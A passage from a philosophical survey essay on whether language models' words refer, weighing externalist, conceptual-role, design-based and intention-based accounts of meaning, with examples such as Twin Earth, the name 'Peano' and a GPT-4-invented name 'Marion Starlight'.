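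A word's role does not settle what it refers to, however. "Water" had the same connections with rivers, rain and thirst on both of Putnam's planets, but it referred to a different liquid on each. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a related objection about "and". A system may obey the rule that "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are true, but an electrical circuit that switches on only when both of its inputs are on has the same structure and does not mean anything by it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, discusses five kinds of "grounding" distinguished by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. Four link a representation to other words, to the senses, to shared practices among speakers or to a body of knowledge, while referential grounding connects it directly with things in the world. Cojocariu agrees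 with them that only referential grounding is relevant to how a language model's words could be about anything.

Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, since they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. Roles may also matter more than reference in determining whether a system thinks in terms of facts. Much of what Glauer and Hildebrandt require is a pattern of connections between claims, such as Mira's claim about the apple here and Jonas's claim about the apple over there. A network could contain these connections regardless of what its word "apple" referred to.

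### Text with a past

Mandelkern and Linzen answer the argument from form more directly. They argue that a model's input consists of strings that people have used to refer to particular things, not bare strings of letters. Suppose a model learns from the same sentence as Luke and later writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Its word "Peano" may trace back to Peano, just as Luke's does. The model would not need to know anything about this history. Even Luke is wrong about his own, since he thinks the name traces back to whoever discovered the proof.

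On their account, the chain extends to the model only if the model belongs to our speech community. They leave open whether it does, but think the ordinary way chatbots converse counts in favour of it. They also leave open whether a model can intend to use words as the community does. If a model needs this intention, they would not demand more of it than of a child, who refers to things without being able to explain what reference is.

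Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably say that he refers to Peano, so isolation from the world does not seem to rule out reference. But the example is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is human and we naturally assume that he means what he writes and wants to get out.

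Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply that the argument applies only to a narrow class of words. The history of "Peano" may lead back to a man, but they doubt that the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to any thing or event in the world. They raise a different problem for "now" and "here", asking where a language model is, and who "us" and "them" could be in its output. This limitation is serious if Glauer and Hildebrandt are right that reference to perceptible things ultimately depends on words such as "this", because a model that may inherit the name "Peano" from people who could once point to him can't inherit their ability to point.

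Baggio and Murphy also deny that words refer. People refer, they say, by using words together with their mental models of the world. Luke's message and the ants' trail look the same to a reader, but she takes only the message to be about Peano, because she assumes that somebody meant something by it. Baggio and Murphy still want to call a language model's statements true or false, so they propose that its text can be *about* electrons without the model or its words referring to them. This concession makes it unclear how much of the disagreement remains, since a sentence can hardly be false about electrons unless something in it picks them out.

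They ask what we should think of a fluent model trained only on ant trails that had accidentally spelled out English sentences. If the trails matched human-written text letter for letter by coincidence, the same training procedure would produce exactly the same network from either source. If reference depends on a word's history, as externalism holds, "Peano" could refer to Peano in the output of the network trained on human text and to nobody in the output of the other, even though no behavioural test or probe could tell the two networks apart.

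### Why not oxygen?

Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, that history alone doesn't explain what words refer to, even when humans use them. To explain why one thing is so rather than another, we have to cite a difference between them. His example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and only about one in ten of them. John has paresis and José does not because John had untreated syphilis and José did not. In the same way, history can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to XYZ, since XYZ played no part in how people on Earth came to use the word. But history alone doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen, since oxygen was also present whenever anyone called a sample of H₂O "water".

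Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could explain the difference, since chemists do not call pure oxygen "water". But chemists also ask for a glass of water at lunch, so other speakers would somehow have to defer only to their scientific usage. Even in the laboratory, a chemist who needs a warm water bath and one who is studying isotopes mean different things by "water". Ostertag acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly endorse the view that history is enough for reference. He takes no position on whether history combined with intentions could explain it.

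Ostertag's problem resembles Quine's about rabbits. Whenever people have applied the word "rabbit" to a rabbit, its undetached parts were there too, so something else must have made the word refer to rabbits rather than to their parts. Presumably it was something about the speakers, such as their treating whole rabbits as the things to name and count. If so, some early speaker had to divide up the world this way, but it does not follow that every later user of the word must. A model might inherit the results of this division without making it. Ostertag's argument is therefore a bigger problem for explaining how words first come to refer than for the idea that a model can borrow their reference. He could reply that borrowing also requires an intention, as Kripke thought.

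### Design in place of intention

Koch (2025) argues that borrowing a name does not require an intention. He assumes that models have no mental states, and argues that the purpose of Kripke's condition is to ensure continuity between earlier and later uses of a name, by excluding cases like the aardvark. People ensure this continuity by intending, when they first learn a name, to use it as others do. After that, it is enough that they don't intend to use it differently, because people mostly use names automatically.

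Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of a speaker's intention to use words as others do. Developers build models to use words as they are used in the training text, and a model without intentions can't decide to use them differently. He extends the argument from names to terms such as "gold" and "money", which people can introduce through examples. He concludes only that the words refer, and leaves aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

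Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, responded the same year with what he considers an easier route to the same conclusion. He uses J. L. Austin's term "phatic act", which means uttering words as part of a language and in accordance with its grammar. Uttering them with a grasp of their meaning is a further step, and asserting something or giving a warning is another. Someone who says "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili noun followed by a verb has still produced a sentence that means that the dog barks, and it could be true. Dust that settled in the same shapes would contain no words. Since models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts, and that their words have their usual meanings whether or not the models grasp them. Unlike Koch's argument, his also covers words such as "not" and "every".

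Green doubts that models use words the way the people who wrote their training text do. For example, a person can look at a beach ball and call it red, while a text-only model cannot. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs*, replies that he was describing what developers build models to do, not claiming that models work as people do. He adds that people can use a name without being able to recognise who or what it names.

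Koch then raises two objections to Green's alternative. One is that phatic acts require intentions, since a cough that sounds like "go" is not an utterance of the word. The other is that a command of grammar is too general to connect a name with a particular person. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody happens to have it, he has not referred to that person.

The made-up name is a good reason to think that grammar is not enough. Koch's objection about intentions is less convincing, because Koch lets a model's design replace the intention that Kripke required. Green could likewise let design replace the intention that Austin required. Developers build models to produce English, so a model's sentences don't resemble English by accident, as a cough might resemble a word.

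Designers' intentions are another possible source of meaning. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names*, opposes Koch's view that chains of communication make a model's names refer, but holds that a model's outputs can still have meaning and be true or false because its designers built it to answer questions with true sentences. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians*, had already raised a difficulty for appeals to designers. If one team built a model as a chatbot and another built an identical model just to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot produced meaningful text.

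### Which bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing can replace a speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment, but what she said is false because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that every expression is open to different interpretations in this way, if only because the same marks could belong to another language, and that words without suitable intentions behind them therefore mean nothing. Sita need not be able to put her intention into words. It is enough that she has separate concepts of the animal and the equipment, and that a thought containing one of them explains what she says.

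They deny that models satisfy even this condition, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers in both senses. That is true only at the start of processing, because later layers change the numbers according to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite evidence that, in the language model BERT, these later representations fall into separate groups for different senses of an ambiguous word. If the representation for the animal sense also leads a model to write about wings rather than cricket, the model comes fairly close to having an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it. Researchers could test whether the representation has this effect by changing it, as they did with the Othello network.

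Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more generally that the internal numbers themselves have many possible interpretations. The same kind of network can process brain scans or the structure of proteins, and nothing in its calculations indicates which. But the same doubt applies to patterns of activity in Sita's brain, so the argument may wrongly imply that she doesn't refer to anything either.

They attribute chatbots' usefulness to what they call ersatz meaning. Readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the text and interpret it accordingly. If a chatbot says a bat is a mammal that can fly, readers take "bat" in the sense that makes this relevant and true, and may learn something. This doesn't explain why the pretence works so well with a chatbot when it would rarely work with ants. A natural explanation is that the people who wrote the training text meant something by it.

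### Libraries and librarians

A library contains many true sentences about Shakespeare but has no beliefs about him. The words in its books refer to him because writers used them to refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether language models are like libraries in this way. They call a word's reference basic if an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions produces the word directly, and derivative otherwise. The words on a photocopy have derivative reference, even if the page blew into the copier by accident.

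Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, and Lederman and Mahowald explain how even these could have borrowed meaning. They describe a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The name gets its meaning from people's use of it, and the structure comes from the original sentence. A program that chose each word at random might also produce a sentence that looks sensible, but only by accident, so the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. Lederman and Mahowald think models resemble the name-swapping program, because models reliably produce text that makes sense, and do so because their training text made sense.

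Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. If English words had quite different meanings but occurred in the same patterns, training would produce the same model. This is another version of Twin Earth, and an externalist can accept that the model would be the same while holding that its words would have inherited different meanings.

New names are harder to explain as borrowing. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the reaction that followed the Terror. They think the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre, although nothing in the training text used it for him. They doubt that its reference could come from the people who trained the model, its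 designers, the user or readers. If randomly generated text happened to form the same request, no user would have intended anything, but the name would seem to refer just as well.

A librarian, unlike a library, can give something a new name. If models have beliefs and intentions, they could do the same, which would explain how "Marion Starlight" could refer. Interpretivists might say that models do have beliefs and intentions, because ascribing them predicts what models do. But the name might refer even if models are more like libraries. The description that introduces it consists of old words with borrowed reference, and perhaps such a description can give a new name borrowed reference too.

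Most of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre alone, something besides those shared details must make it do so. Researchers could look for activity associated with Robespierre while the model writes about Starlight, replace it with activity for Saint-Just, and see whether later sentences change to fit him. Such a change would suggest that the model was keeping track of one particular man under the new name.

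### Stating a fact and grasping it

A sentence in a model's output may be about Peano and true even if the model does not think of anything as a fact about Peano. The table shows what each account implies about the sentence and about the model's thinking.

| Account | Does "Peano" in the output refer to Peano? | Does the account credit the model with grasping what the sentence states? |
|---|---|---|
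| Form alone gives no meaning | No, if the argument covers reference | No |
| Meaning lies in conceptual roles | Roles alone do not settle it | In part, if the model has some of the right roles |
| A word's history carries its reference | Yes, if the model belongs to the speech community | No |
| Design replaces the intention to use a name as others do | Yes | No |
| Using words by the rules of grammar is enough | Yes | No |
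| The designers' purposes give outputs their meaning | It can | No |
| Only people refer | No, but the text can be about Peano | No |
| Words need a speaker's intentions, which models lack | No | No |
| The model is like a library | Yes, by borrowing | No |
| The model is like a librarian | Yes, possibly in its own right | It has beliefs, but they might not divide the world into facts as an adult's do |

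On several accounts, a model's sentences can state facts, but only conceptual roles and the comparison with a librarian give any support to the idea that the model grasps those facts. Borrowed reference requires even less than reference to facts de re. A photocopy of Luke's message refers to Peano even though the copier isn't responding to any fact about him.

The externalists' own examples show why borrowing a name is not enough for reference. Luke, in Mandelkern and Linzen's example, has no real knowledge of Peano, but he takes the name to stand for somebody about whom people can be right or wrong. He can wonder whether Peano really found the proof, and when a lecturer corrects him, he can say that he was wrong about Peano all along. He can still think in terms of people and facts, as can the speaker who confuses elms with beeches and, presumably, Izzy. These examples show that someone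 who already thinks this way can refer to a thing while knowing almost nothing about it, but they don't show that a system acquires this way of thinking along with the name.

The history of a system's words may determine which facts its sentences are about, but not whether it thinks in terms of facts. On Glauer and Hildebrandt's account, thinking in terms of facts depends on a system's inner workings and dispositions. The two identical networks share both, so either both think in terms of facts or neither does, even though "Peano" refers to Peano only in the output of the network that learned from people. Similarly, people on Earth and Twin Earth both thought in terms of facts, though the facts were about different liquids.
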